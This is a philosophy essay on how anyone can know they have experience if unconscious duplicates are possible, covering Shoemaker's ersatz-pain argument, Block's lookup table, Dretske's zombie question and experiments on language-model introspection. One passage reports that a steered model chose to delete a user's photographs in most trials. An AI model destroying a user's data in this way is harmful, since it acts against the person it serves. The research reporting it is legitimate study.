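# How anyone could know they have experience if unconscious duplicates are possible

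## Experience, introspective reports and three kinds of unconscious duplicate

Most people would say they know that they have experiences, such as feeling pain, seeing colors and tasting coffee, and little else seems as certain to them. Philosophers of mind ask what this knowledge rests on. The question is hard because it seems there could be systems that make all the same claims about themselves and feel nothing. Suppose a person and a machine each burn a hand on a stove and say "I am in pain", but only the person feels anything. The damage puts the machine in an inner state that makes it pull away, avoid the stove from then on, and classify itself as being in pain. Its sentence comes from that classification, much as the person's sentence comes from what the person thinks. Both are sincere in that sense, and the machine is neither lying nor playing a recording.

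Experience here means what philosophers call phenomenal consciousness. A state is an experience if there is something it is like to be in it. *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (Chalmers, 2018) gives the examples of pain and the sight of a bright red square. A background belief, such as the belief that Paris is in France when one is not thinking about it, is not an experience. In *AI and Consciousness* (2026), Schwitzgebel asks readers to pinch the back of a hand and notice the sting, then compare it with the early visual processing that works out an object's shape from light on the retina, which nobody feels. He defines experience by example because researchers agree on no other definition. The philosopher Ned Block likewise said on the podcast Mindscape in January 2026 that no one can define it and "you really kind of have to point to it." Pointing to examples is a reasonable way to fix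 the subject, but it already raises the difficulty that the machine at the stove, given Schwitzgebel's instructions, would also pinch its hand and report a sting.

An introspective judgment is a judgment about one's own experience, such as the thought that one is in pain. An introspective report is the outward statement of such a judgment. Chalmers treats the report as a fairly superficial expression of the underlying state, and the two can differ. A patient under a paralyzing drug may judge that the pain is terrible and report nothing, while an actor can report agony and judge that all is well. The judgment matters more in what follows, because someone silently wondering whether they have experience has no report to rely on. Neither term implies that the judgment is true. Some philosophers would also deny that the machine's self-classification is a judgment about pain in the full sense,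 so "judgment" here covers whatever plays the role in a system that judging plays in a person.

### Three duplicates

The problem depends heavily on how much of the person's inner life the machine copies. A behavioral duplicate copies the least. It gives the same outputs as the person for every possible input, whatever happens inside it. The best-known example is a giant lookup table that Block described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Two people could type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. A team of programmers picks out the ones in which one party's replies make sense, perhaps by asking what a particular person would answer, and stores them all. When a questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second line. After the questioner replies, the machine repeats the search with all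 three lines and prints a fourth. Block argued that the same method could produce behavior in general, because an intelligent being could have senses that register only finitely many different inputs in a given time.

Such a machine would print "I am in pain" at the right moments by searching a list, without sharing any of the person's inner processes. Nothing in it arises from an injury and goes on to cause worry or a wish for relief. It makes introspective reports but, on any ordinary understanding, no introspective judgments. Block concluded that the machine has no more intelligence than a toaster. One might draw a similar conclusion about pain, though Schwitzgebel is more cautious about a similar rulebook because intuitions formed on familiar objects may be a poor guide to anything so large.

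Block also imagined a reader asking him how he could be sure that he was not such a machine. He thought the question slightly facetious. He replied that it defies common sense to think that someone long ago recorded both the question and his answer and put them in his brain, and that experiments in cognitive psychology are overwhelming evidence against it. This seems right, so ordinary evidence about how people think can rule out the possibility that they work by lookup table.

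It does not work against a functional duplicate, which is a behavioral duplicate whose inner states also stand in the same causal relations to one another as the person's do. Block also sketched an example of this kind, a computer that holds a complete theory of how neurons work and a record of the present state of every neuron in someone's brain, and that calculates from moment to moment how those states change. If it is connected to a robot body, it will pull its hand off the stove. Each step among the person's neurons between the burn and the words, including the steps that make up the judgment, has a counterpart in the computer. The computer lacks the cells themselves, with their chemistry and metabolism.

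Not every simulation would be a functional duplicate. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) point out that a climate model simulates a storm because people interpret its variables as pressures and temperatures. They hold that a system implements a computation only if its physical states lead to one another as the computation requires, across the whole range of inputs and disturbances and not just in one recorded run. The neuron-by-neuron simulation would have to meet this stricter standard.

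A physical duplicate is an atom-for-atom copy of the person that has no experience. Philosophers call it a zombie, and some use the idea to argue for dualism, the view that experience is something beyond the physical world. Every physical process in the person also occurs in the duplicate. If the person smells roasting coffee and says how lovely it is, the same brain events make the duplicate say the same words.

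### Functionalism and hardware-level theories

Whether a functional duplicate would lack experience depends on what experience is, and the main theories disagree about that. Functionalism is the view that a state is a pain because of the role it plays in the system, whatever the system is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple example in which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be out of the state, anxiety, and, unless some stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. A certain kind of neural activity might play this role in humans, and something based on silicon might play it in a Martian, who would then also be in pain. Computational functionalism is the narrower view that the roles in question are computations, so the right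 program produces experience on any machine that can run it. If a functionalist theory of this kind is true of experience, and the simulation reproduces the roles that matter, then the simulation feels the burn and an unconscious duplicate of that sort is impossible.

Functionalists treat physical differences between two systems as irrelevant if the systems do the same information processing. Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, illustrate such differences with an AND gate, a component whose output is on only when both of its inputs are on. One can build it from wires with two switches in a row, so that current gets through only if both are closed, or from water pipes with two valves in a row, so that water gets through only if both are open. Block uses "role" for what causes what, and "realizer" for the physical state or material that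 fills the role in a given system. The two gates have the same role but different realizers, current in one and water in the other.

On a hardware-level theory, experience depends on physical features that a computer running the same software could lack. Integrated information theory, for example, ties experience to Φ, a measure of how far a system's causal structure is irreducible to that of its parts. The relevant structure is that of the machine's physical components, which may be arranged nothing like a brain even when the program copies the brain exactly. On this theory, as Kanai and Ma explain, even a perfect functional simulation need not preserve experience. On biological naturalism, the subject of the neuroscientist Anil Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), only the right kind of living system has experience. Block is sympathetic, though he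 told Mindscape that he emphasizes mechanisms while Seth emphasizes the material. Block thinks neurons built around different ions might support experience just as well if they worked in a similar way. He added that he finds a biological requirement about as plausible as the computational view and has no strong evidence for the requirement.

Klatzmann and Doerig distinguish two forms of biological naturalism. The first holds that a machine could do all of the brain's information processing and still feel nothing. Only this view allows a functional duplicate without experience and so raises the problem about self-knowledge. The second holds that only living things can do that processing. If so, no computer will ever match the person state for state, and the machine at the stove is at best a good imitation. Klatzmann and Doerig think many current biological naturalists lean toward the second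 view.

### What "possible" means

People who discuss these duplicates call them possible in several senses, and it matters which one they mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* counts something as conceivable if reasoning alone cannot rule it out. Being able to picture the thing or understand the words is not enough. Someone can understand the claim that a circle's circumference divided by its diameter is a rational number, but mathematicians have proved that it is not, so the claim is not conceivable in this sense.

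Something is logically possible if a full description of it contains no contradiction. Many philosophers also ask whether it is metaphysically possible, meaning whether the world could really have been that way. On a common view, we can conceive of water turning out not to be H2O, but because water is H2O, it could not have been anything else. One of the main disputes about zombies is whether conceivability shows metaphysical possibility.

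Possibility under the actual laws of nature is narrower still. Block's example is a world in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. Such a world can be described without contradiction, but it would violate the laws of our universe.

An unconscious duplicate is possible only if the system could exist without having experience. For the lookup table, the main doubt is whether it could exist. Block guessed that there are about 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation uses about a hundred of them, which gives (10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup> = 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Schwitzgebel estimates that five minutes of written Chinese would require a rulebook of roughly 10<sup>1000</sup> pages. Block replied to the objection about size that his argument needed only logical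 possibility, which philosophers usually grant the table. He also speculated that infinitely divisible matter, if there is any, could hold the tapes.

With the simulation, the doubt shifts to whether experience would be missing. Block thought a machine that simulates neurons was closer to being possible under the laws of nature than one that tracks every particle in the body. Some biological naturalists object that a digital computer, which works with finite precision, cannot exactly follow the brain's continuous and perhaps chaotic activity. Klatzmann and Doerig answer that climate models have the same limitation and still capture the features of the weather that matter. That is a reasonable answer about what consciousness might need, but it does not show that a computer could be an exact duplicate, which has to match the person's behavior for every input. If we set this worry aside, hardware-level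 theorists can accept that an unconscious simulation is possible under the actual laws. A functionalist can agree that the machine could exist but will say that it would have experience.

The physical duplicate raises the opposite doubt from the lookup table. Atoms can clearly be arranged as they are in a person, since people exist, but philosophers disagree about whether that arrangement could lack experience. Almost no one thinks it could under the actual laws of nature. Even dualists can hold that those laws produce experience in anything with the right kind of brain. Many philosophers grant that zombies are conceivable, fewer grant that they are metaphysically possible, and some deny that they are even conceivable. *The Conscious Mind* (Chalmers 1996) argues that zombies are logically possible, but that in our world every system with the right functional organization has experience, whatever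 it is made of. Chalmers can therefore accept that an unconscious simulation is logically possible and still expect an actual one to feel pain.

The difference affects how seriously to take the threat, because a zombie could exist only in a world with different laws, while an unconscious simulation could already exist in ours if some hardware-level theory is true.

### The question

Klatzmann and Doerig imagine a patient in whom a digital chip replaces a part of the brain crucial for consciousness. The chip does the same information processing, so the patient still insists that nothing has changed. A theorist who thinks that biology matters in itself must allow that the patient's experience may have changed or gone. Klatzmann and Doerig object that no experiment could support this, because tests of consciousness ultimately rely on what subjects report or do, and the patient's reports and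 behavior are unchanged. Their objection is about what scientists can learn from outside. One can also ask what the patient can know, and then what someone who has had no operation can know.

This differs from the old problem of other minds, in which a person starts from their own experience and asks whether the behavior of others is good enough evidence that they have experience too. Unconscious duplicates make that problem harder, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on zombies notes that they bring it back. But someone could give up all hope of knowing whether other people have experience and still feel certain of their own. Chalmers writes that "we are surer of the existence of conscious experience" than of anything else in the world. He may be right about how sure people are, but an unconscious duplicate would judge itself to be just as sure and would write the same sentence.

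Suppose a system could say and judge everything that a person says and judges about their own experience, yet have no experience. How could any person then know that they are not such a system? The question is how people know that they have experience, and one can ask it without doubting that they do.

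## The argument that unconscious duplicates would leave no one knowing they have experience

Sydney Shoemaker raised this question in *Functionalism and Qualia* (1975), a defense of functionalism. Ned Block and Jerry Fodor had objected that two states might play the same causal role even though only one of them had any feeling. A functionalist would then have to say that someone could be in pain while feeling nothing, which Block and Fodor thought unacceptable. Philosophers now use the term "ersatz pain" for a state that has the whole causal role of pain but no feeling. Shoemaker answered that if ersatz pain were possible, people could not know that their own pain was genuine.

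His answer depends on how much the causal role of pain includes. Pain makes people wince, and it makes them believe that they have been cut or burned. It also tends to make them judge that they feel a certain way that they dislike. Ersatz pain plays the whole role, so it would cause this judgment too. Someone who had it could attend carefully to a burned hand and sincerely conclude that it hurt. Shoemaker asked "with what right" each of us rejects the suggestion that we are in that position, or that everyone is.

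Shoemaker imagined a brain scan showing that a man who says he is in pain lacks the brain state that the rest of us have when we think we are in pain. This would count against the man only if we already knew that our own brain state comes with feeling, and our only evidence for that is our behavior and introspection. The man has just as much evidence of both kinds, so if it is enough for us, it is enough for him. Shoemaker concluded that the scan shows only that pain is realized by a different physical state in him. A hardware-level theorist has to resist this conclusion, because on such a theory the physical difference might be what matters for feeling.

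The argument runs as follows:

1. If ersatz pain is possible, then whether a state feels like anything makes no difference to the behavior and the introspective judgments that it tends to cause.
2. If it makes no difference to these, then nobody can know whether any state feels like anything, even in their own case.
3. People do know that some of their own states feel like something.
4. So ersatz pain is impossible.

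Shoemaker supported the second premise by arguing that nobody could infer the feeling from its effects. If the feeling had effects of its own, one could describe it partly by those effects, and a state without it would then differ in causal role. He acknowledged that he was assuming a causal theory of knowledge, on which nobody can know about a feature that makes no difference to what a state causes. On a causal theory of reference, people could not even name such a feature.

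Macpherson (2010) shows in *A Disjunctive Theory of Introspection* that the argument extends from single states to whole systems. An unconscious functional duplicate would have an ersatz state wherever the person has an experience, so if ersatz states are impossible, the duplicate is too. Macpherson also merges the first two premises into the claim that if ersatz states are possible, we do not know whether we have experience. This linking premise connects what could exist with what actual people know, and most of the dispute is about whether it is true.

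### Three conclusions from the same premises

If the linking premise is true, either unconscious duplicates are impossible or no one knows they have experience, but the premise doesn't settle which. Shoemaker rejected the possibility of duplicates because he thought it absurd that when ordinary people talk about how they feel, or how things look and smell to them, they are talking about something nobody could ever know about.

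Shoemaker also replied to Block and Fodor in particular, whose objection needed the claim that nothing counts as pain unless it feels like something. People accept that claim because they think they know their pains by how those pains feel. If the feeling were unknowable, he wrote, it would be "just good sense" to deny that pain requires it. A functionalist could then call ersatz pain a pain, and the objection would fail. I think this works well against a critic of functionalism. It is less help to someone who wonders whether they feel anything, because they would have to assume the third premise, which is what they were wondering about.

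In *Introspection and Phenomenal Character*, Shoemaker describes the character of an experience as "self-intimating", meaning that it is in the nature of an experience that the subject becomes aware of its character, at least on reflection. This ties experience closely to judgment, but it doesn't imply that whoever makes the judgment has the experience. It rules out a pain that its owner could never notice, but not ersatz pain, in which the judgment occurs without the experience.

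The philosopher Georges Rey instead gives up the claim that we know we have experience. His example, as Pećnjak (2005) describes it in *How to Eliminate Computational Eliminativism*, is a computer that has sensors, forms hypotheses about what they register and chooses actions by its preferences. It monitors its own states, and being in a state reliably causes it to describe that state in English. Rey also programs it to insist that no theory or instrument could ever give it reason to think that it is not conscious here and now.

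Hadinia, Hemmati Moghaddam and Abbasi (2021), in *A defence of phenomenal consciousness (Qualia)*, reconstruct Rey's argument about this machine. Most people doubt that it has experience. If a machine with all these abilities may still lack experience, then none of the abilities is a good candidate for experience. But people find these same abilities in themselves, so they have reason to doubt their own experience too. Rey (2016) goes further in *Taking Consciousness Seriously*. He treats the kind of consciousness that people grant to humans and deny to desktop computers as an illusion. We project it onto things that look and act like us, he argues, and cannot entirely get rid of it.

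Pećnjak objects that two different things can fit one computational description. The formula for gravitational attraction has the same form as the formula for the attraction between electric charges, but nobody concludes that gravity is electricity. Rey's list may likewise describe only one aspect of the human mind. That seems to me a good reason not to infer that people lack experience, but it does not explain how they know they have it. Pećnjak appeals to the difference between dreamless sleep and a walk through an art gallery, but concedes that Rey's machine would describe the difference in the same way. He also points out that one could argue in reverse that, since people are certainly conscious, any device with these abilities must be conscious too. This is close to Shoemaker's conclusion, though it requires much less of the machine, which need only meet eight general conditions rather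 than match a person state for state.

The remaining option is to accept that unconscious duplicates are possible and that people know they have experience, and to reject the premise that the first rules out the second. Macpherson does this with a theory on which introspecting an experience differs in kind from what happens in the duplicate. *Phenomenal Qualities as Neurofunctional States*, a dissertation, also rejects this premise. It recasts Shoemaker's argument as a clash between unconscious duplicates and a weak form of incorrigibility, which is roughly a protection against being wrong about one's own experience. It replies that a person's situation differs enough from a functional twin's for the person to have this protection even if the twin does not. The dissertation still agrees with Shoemaker about the duplicates, because it concludes from an analysis of mental concepts that ersatz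 pain is impossible.

Hardware-level theorists who accept that a computer could be an unconscious functional duplicate under the actual laws of nature cannot adopt Shoemaker's conclusion. They have to reject the linking premise or admit that they do not know they have experience.

Shoemaker's argument can be challenged by comparing it, as Macpherson does, with the argument from hallucination, which starts from the claim that one could have any perceptual experience while hallucinating and asks how anyone then knows what is in front of them. By Shoemaker's reasoning, since we do know there are tables, hallucinations that we cannot tell from seeing a table must be impossible. Hardly anyone would accept this, and most would say instead that we can know about tables even though such hallucinations are possible. However, Shoemaker's argument relies on more than the possibility of a mistake. When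 someone sees a table, the table helps cause the belief that it is there. If Shoemaker is right that ersatz pain would make feeling irrelevant to everything a pain does, then feeling never helps cause the belief that one feels something.

### Same evidence, same method and idle experience

At least three claims could support the linking premise: that the duplicate has the same evidence as the person, that it uses the same method to reach its judgment, or that experience plays no part in causing the judgment, even in people. These claims are easy to confuse, but someone can accept any one of them and deny the others.

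Most people would say that they have evidence the duplicate lacks, namely the pain. Macpherson agrees that on the usual view the experience is itself the evidence, so a duplicate without experience does not have it. McGinn argues similarly in *Believing Zombies* that we believe we are conscious because we are and because the fact is evident to us. On this view, unconscious creatures with the same belief would look for grounds, find none and, if they were minimally rational, give it up.

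But McGinn's creatures cannot be functional duplicates. If the person reflects and keeps the belief, a functional duplicate must do the same, and it will also judge that its grounds are excellent. McGinn may still be right that the duplicate would hold its belief for no good reason, but the duplicate could not notice this.

This is why Macpherson does not think the difference in evidence settles the question. The worry is that our judgments might block our access to the experience. Someone may be convinced that they have the pain as well as the belief in it, but their duplicate is just as convinced of having both, and one may start to wonder whether anyone has access to more than their own beliefs.

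Saying that people *seem* to themselves to have experience does not help much. Hadinia and colleagues ask what "seem" means in this reply. If it means that people believe they have experience, the machine believes it too. If it means some immediate perception that people have and machines lack, the reply assumes the difference it was supposed to establish. Such replies rest on the assumption that people can be wrong about the color of an object but not about how the color seems to them. Frankish (2025) calls this the Cartesian view and argues against it in *Consciousness is not what it seems*.

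The premise that a person and their unconscious duplicate have the same evidence is true only if evidence is limited to states they share, such as judgments and dispositions to judge. If an experience can be evidence just by occurring in someone who attends to it, the person has evidence that the duplicate lacks. The duplicate's equal confidence does not settle which view of evidence is right, because someone can wrongly claim to have evidence that another person does have. Anyone who holds that an experience can be evidence in this way still has to explain how it becomes evidence for the person, and the most developed explanations appeal to acquaintance.

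The same-method premise raises a different problem, because whether two methods are the same depends on how one describes them. Suppose two people read the time from wall clocks, one of which stopped yesterday. They use the same method if the method is reading a clock, but not if it is reading a working clock. Similarly, a person and a functional duplicate both go from a state caused by injury, through the same causal steps, to the judgment that they are in pain. They share a method if one describes it by those steps, but if one describes it as attending to an experience, only the person uses it.

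Kim (2025) in effect chooses the second description in *The Epistemic Asymmetry of Consciousness Self-Reports*. Kim separates the wording of a report from its origin and assumes that a valid judgment about whether one is conscious requires direct, first-person access to experience. Only conscious systems have that access, so no unconscious system can validly judge whether it is conscious. It also follows that nothing can validly judge that it *lacks* consciousness, so an unconscious duplicate could never find out by introspection that it was one.

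The proof is short because it relies heavily on its assumptions, and Kim does not claim that it lets anyone verify a positive report. A system may say that it is conscious because it has judged validly or because it is reproducing a pattern, and no one can tell which from the report alone. A person who silently asks whether their own judgment has the right origin faces the same problem, since their duplicate would also answer yes. Even if the person and the duplicate use the same method, concluding that the person lacks knowledge requires a further principle, for example that a method which leads one system into error cannot give another system knowledge.

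The idle-experience premise comes closest to what Shoemaker wrote, but the possibility of a functional duplicate isn't enough to establish it. Water can produce the output of an AND gate made of pipes even though a gate made of wires works without water. Similarly, a feeling might cause a person's judgment even if some other state might play the same role in a machine. Block replied to Shoemaker along these lines in 1980, and Shoemaker answered him the following year. The premise is harder to avoid with a physical duplicate, which has every physical cause of the person's judgment, with nothing replaced.

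These premises are independent, so a reply that refutes one may not refute the other. If people's feelings cause their judgments, experience is not idle, but a sceptic can still say that the resulting judgments are the only evidence anyone has. Some philosophers think that people are aware of their experiences in a way that does not depend on causation. They could accept that experience is idle and still deny that the duplicate has the same evidence.

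### What the duplicate has to share

These premises are all weak if the duplicate shares only the person's words. A recording of someone saying "I am in pain" only replays what that person said and makes no judgment. Block's lookup table makes no judgment either, so it has neither the person's evidence nor their method. Anyone silently judging that their hand hurts already differs from the table in the relevant way.

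A functional duplicate says that it has experience through the same sequence of causes as a person. If this sequence can run without experience, then pointing to it in oneself does not show that one has experience. The argument depends on the duplicate sharing this sequence, which a system can lack even if it behaves very much like a person.

Current language models are the obvious test, because they talk fluently about experience and many people think they have none. Their talk derives from human text, which Schwitzgebel develops into what he calls the mimicry argument. As he defines mimicry, the mimic has an observable feature because that feature resembles one belonging to something else, the model, and because of how some observer, the receiver, responds to the resemblance. The viceroy butterfly, for example, has wings patterned like the monarch's. Monarchs are toxic, so predators that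 have learned to avoid them also avoid viceroys. Once we know the viceroy is a mimic, we can no longer infer from its wings that it is toxic. It might be, but we would need separate evidence.

A language model mimics people by reproducing their sentences, and the user is the receiver. A person's description of a pain normally indicates a conscious speaker. A language model trained to produce text like ours would give a similar description whether or not it had any experience, so its description is poor evidence that it does. Schwitzgebel draws only this weak conclusion. The argument undercuts one reason for thinking that the system is conscious, but gives no reason for thinking that it is not. The argument also applies less straightforwardly the more that later training rewards a system for being right or useful instead of for resembling human text. AlphaGo, which learned Go by playing against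 itself, was never a mimic in this sense. He thinks current language models are still close enough to their origins as mimics for the argument to apply.

The same caution applies when a model denies having experience. Kim notes that developers' policies and training can cause a model to output "I am not conscious" without any self-assessment.

I do not think the existence of such mimics, by itself, gives people any reason to doubt that they have experience. Nobody who learns that viceroy butterflies copy monarchs starts to doubt that monarchs are toxic. The original explains the copy, which leaves open why the original is as it is. A language model writes that pain is awful because people wrote it first, and people may have written it because pain *is* awful. A sceptic would need a case in which such talk arose with no experience anywhere in its history. Suppose that a group of machines that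 had never encountered human language began to tell one another that there was something it was like to be damaged. If we somehow knew that they had no experience, we would know that such talk can start without it, and we would have to ask what started ours.

The computer simulation of a person's neurons falls between these cases. Although its organization comes from a human brain, it generates its own reports. If it burns its hand tomorrow in a way no one has before, its description of the burn will come from its own inner states. One could still object that it makes such judgments only because the person it copies had experiences. That objection would not apply to a functional duplicate that evolved on its own from different materials, so hardware-level theorists cannot rely on it unless they deny that such a duplicate is possible.

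A sceptic may reply that people are mimics too, since children learn the words "pain" and "feel" from adults, and people have heard or read most of what they say about consciousness. Schwitzgebel distinguishes this kind of learning from mimicry. A child who hears an adult call an unfamiliar object a "blicket" and repeats the word is imitating the adult, but the best explanation of what the child says is that the child knows the object is a blicket. The same holds for pain. A child who has learned the word from others and then falls in an empty room can think "that hurts" with no one there to copy or impress.

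This answers the charge of mimicry but does not settle whether the child has experience. Adults can see the blicket and correct the child's mistakes. They cannot see the pain, so they rely on bruises and tears to teach the word, and an unconscious functional duplicate of the child would have those too. The duplicate would learn the word just as quickly and use it just as well on new occasions. The child's learning shows that the report tracks some inner state, but a sceptic can grant that and still ask whether the state has any feeling. The charge of mimicry has more force against theoretical talk about experience. Someone who says they are surer of their experience than of anything else may partly be repeating what philosophers have said since Descartes.

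### Whether language models can report their own internal states

If a functional duplicate differs from a mimic because its inner states cause its reports, then researchers can look for such causes in language models. They alter a model's activations, the numbers its layers pass to one another, and ask the model whether anything has changed. Claude models can sometimes identify a concept injected this way, according to the survey of earlier work in *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026). Such answers need careful controls because an injection can simply make "yes" more likely, as *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found in small models. It tested for this with questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

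*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, November 2026) describes an experiment about pain that used three open-weight models, Llama with 8 billion parameters and Qwen with 7 and 32 billion. Earlier researchers had found a pattern of activity in such models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other unpleasant states. Ferrara added this pattern to a model's activity while it read a neutral task and wrote its answer. Ferrara then asked the model whether anything had changed, and had it choose between pain, sadness, fear, a change with no emotional character, and nothing.

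Ferrara used 120 tasks, three wordings of the question and four strengths of the pattern, and also ran two kinds of comparison trials: sham trials with no injection, and trials with random patterns that disrupted the model's output about as much. In a further condition, the model saw the answer it had written under the pattern, but with the pattern removed. This condition matters because a model could infer from its own gloomy prose that something was wrong, which would not be introspection.

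The larger Qwen model never named pain in 2,880 trials with the pain pattern. But the information was present in the activations just before the report, where a simple classifier could distinguish pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy across the models. The pattern also affected what the models did. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, the larger Qwen deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials under the pain pattern and in 16% to 29% under the sadness pattern.

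Ferrara also kept the pattern switched on while the models answered. At about the strength used in the original research, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of reports. At the highest strength, Llama named pain in 37.8% of reports, but the same altered Llama also answered "pain" 38.3% of the time when judging the emotional tone of a neutral passage by someone else. Its reports of pain are therefore not good evidence of introspection.

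"Pain" may not be the right name for the pattern. When Ferrara had Llama complete sentences that ended in "I feel:" while the pattern was active, it tended to write about guilt, shame and failure, and none of its completions contained a word for physical pain. So the models may have failed to answer "pain" partly because they would not have used the experimenters' label. However, they rarely reported any change at all unless they had an adapter (a small set of additional trained weights) that made them less likely to deny feelings. The models are also small by late 2026 standards, and the result may not carry over to the largest ones.

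Other results are more favorable to introspection. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave three open models the same text each time, injected a concept at one of ten positions in it or at none, and asked them to identify the position. The models picked the right position in 44% to 66% of trials on average, against 10% for guessing, although the researchers had first selected the concepts that worked best. Since the text never changed, the answer had to come from the model's internal state. The review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence that models have privileged access to their own states as mixed, which seems fair.

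Ferrara gave the models another adapter and trained it on 80 of the tasks to name the injected state. The models then named pain correctly in every trial on the 40 tasks they had not seen. The visible text was the same in every condition, so the reports depended on the internal state. Ferrara had taught the models what to say, but on each new task they produced the word "pain" because the pain pattern was active. This is a very small part of the causal role of pain, and nobody knows whether the state feels like anything. But a report can evidently track an inner state without anyone having settled that question, and the sceptic suspects that people's reports about their own pain are like this too.

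## Dretske's question: what tells you that you are aware of anything

Shoemaker's argument relies on a state that does everything pain does without any feeling. The philosopher Fred Dretske arrived at a similar problem without relying on such a state. In *How Do You Know You Are Not a Zombie?* (2003), he started from ordinary perception, such as seeing a bottle of beer in the fridge. He accepted that people know they are conscious, but found it surprisingly hard to explain how they know it.

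Dretske used the word "zombies" for human-like creatures that are not conscious of anything, not for physical duplicates of us. Byrne (2012), in *Knowing What I See*, compares them to household robots that a casual observer would take for people, and thinks only a hard-line behaviorist would deny that they could exist. Dretske did not much care whether they could, because he used them only to ask how we know that we are conscious.

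### What perception leaves out

Suppose a father watches his son do somersaults in the living room. Dretske assumed that the father sees the boy directly, not through an inner picture, as when people watch the Olympics on television. The father is then aware of the boy, his movements and the room. All of these would be the same if the father closed his eyes, or if a zombie stood in his place, so nothing he sees is evidence that he sees it.

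Feeling where our limbs are and when our muscles are tired is no better evidence that we are aware, because a zombie's limbs also have positions and its muscles also tire. We also see from a point of view, with some surfaces visible and others not, and a zombie has no point of view. But Dretske replied that we do not see the point of view itself, just as we do not feel the boundary between the objects we are touching and the ones we are not.

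You notice a difference when you close your eyes, but the newspaper on the table stays as it was, so the difference is not in what you see. Dretske drew the same contrast for touch. You can feel that sandpaper is rougher than glass, but you cannot feel the difference between feeling the glass and not feeling it. He asked how you know that there is such a difference.

Byrne considers whether you could know that you see something from evidence about your own body. We can tell that someone else sees a hawk if they are facing it with their eyes open, and we could apply the same test to ourselves. Byrne agrees that this would be a way of knowing, but argues that it is not the way we use. Suppose a bizarre illness has made your eyelids transparent without your knowledge, and you turn toward the hawk and close your eyes. The evidence about your body now suggests that you see nothing, yet if someone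 asked whether you saw a hawk, you would say yes without hesitation.

Dretske once thought that people infer that they are seeing something from what they see, much as a driver infers from the fuel gauge that the tank is empty. Aydede (2002), in *Is Introspection Inferential?*, objects that inferring "I am seeing the ball as red" from "the ball is red" requires a further premise, that if the ball is red, one is seeing it as red. People know that this premise is often false, since balls stay red when nobody is looking. By 2003 Dretske had given up his earlier view, and he thanked the philosopher Andreas Kemmerling for showing him that he did not know he was conscious in the way he had thought.

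### Crocks and protopain

Pain looks like a better case than somersaults. The boy can go on tumbling when nobody watches, but many people think pain can't exist unless someone feels it. If they are right, anyone aware of a pain is aware of something no zombie could have. Dretske wrote that this argument had convinced him until a year earlier.

He changed his mind by thinking about what he called crocks, which are rocks that you see. If you close your eyes, every crock in front of you stops being a crock, just as a man stops being a husband when he divorces. The rock is still there, but it has lost its relation to you. There could be no crocks if you were a zombie, so if you see a crock, you are certainly conscious. But you can't use crocks to find out that you are conscious, because they look exactly like rocks. To know that the thing in front of you is a crock, you would already have to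 know that you see it.

Dretske thought that pains might be like crocks, his word for rocks that someone is aware of. He called what is left of a pain without your awareness of it protopain. Protopain has all the properties you are aware of when you are in pain, and lacks only your awareness of it. On the theory of sensation he favored, pain is the perception of a bodily condition such as an injury, so protopain is just the injury, which is still there under anesthesia. A zombie could have protopain too. Dretske argued that nothing in what you are aware of shows that you have pain and not merely protopain.

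Pain is necessarily conscious, but Dretske thought this did not explain how you know you are aware of it. It implies only that if something is a pain, you are aware of it. To conclude that you are aware of it, you have to know that it is a pain, and on Dretske's account this includes knowing that you are aware of it. Some people replied impatiently that they *were* in pain and knew it. Dretske agreed, but pointed out that they had not said how they knew.

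Two philosophers separately asked Dretske why anything should be left once awareness is subtracted from pain. Taking the oddness away from the number 3, for example, does not leave a number that is otherwise like 3. Dretske answered in *The Epistemology of Pain* that a person in pain is aware of qualities such as the pain's location, duration and intensity, and that these remain. This answer works fairly well for location and duration, which an injury can have, but it is much less clear that an unfelt injury can have the quality of hurting. If hurting belongs to the experience and not to the damaged tissue, protopain lacks what a person in pain notices, and the comparison with crocks fails. The comparison mainly convinces people who already think that pain is the perception of something in the body.

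### Awareness of awareness

Dretske also considered pain as a possible way to tell that you are not a zombie. If pain is the awareness of an injury, then someone who is aware of their pain is aware of an awareness, which is nothing like an injury, just as seeing a rock does not look like a rock. Zombies are not aware of anything, so a person who could observe their own awareness would have found something zombies lack.

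The way we know we are conscious is usually called introspection. Dretske agreed that we know it by introspection, but he thought this trivial, because "introspection" is just a word for however we know our own minds. To explain how we know, we would have to say what we are aware of when we introspect and how we recognize it. Someone who finds beer in the fridge sees a bottle and recognizes it by how it looks. Dretske could find nothing comparable in his own mind, because he had experiences of beer bottles but no experiences of those experiences. William Lycan, a leading defender of an inner sense, accepted that this sense does not represent experiences as having properties. A person can be aware *that* they see an ant, but saying so only repeats that they know it, without explaining how.

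This step relies on what philosophers call the transparency of experience. When people try to attend to an experience, they seem to find only what it is an experience of. Someone who tries to examine their sensation of blue ends up examining the blue. G. E. Moore observed this in 1903, but he also thought we could make out the awareness itself if we looked attentively enough and knew there was something to look for. Ramm (2024) takes this suggestion seriously in *How to Know That You're Not a Zombie*.

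Some experiences may also be exceptions. If you press on a closed eye, you see patches of light that do not seem to belong to any object, and some philosophers say the blur in blurry vision is similar. Ramm accepts that such cases weaken the argument but denies that they answer it, since people can find out that they are conscious without pressing on their eyes.

In *Knowledge of Perception*, Stoljar doubts that the argument needs transparency. He thinks it is enough that the facts we learn by looking, such as that the boy is in the living room, do not support the claim that we are looking. He is right about the first part of the argument. But if people could observe their own experiences, they would have the evidence that the scene doesn't provide. Dretske therefore needs transparency, or some other objection to inner observation. He also relied on Shoemaker's criticisms of the idea that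 we perceive our own minds. Transparency is more convincing for sight than for pain or emotion, so the argument is stronger for seeing the hawk than for feeling a burned hand.

### How the problem differs from Shoemaker's

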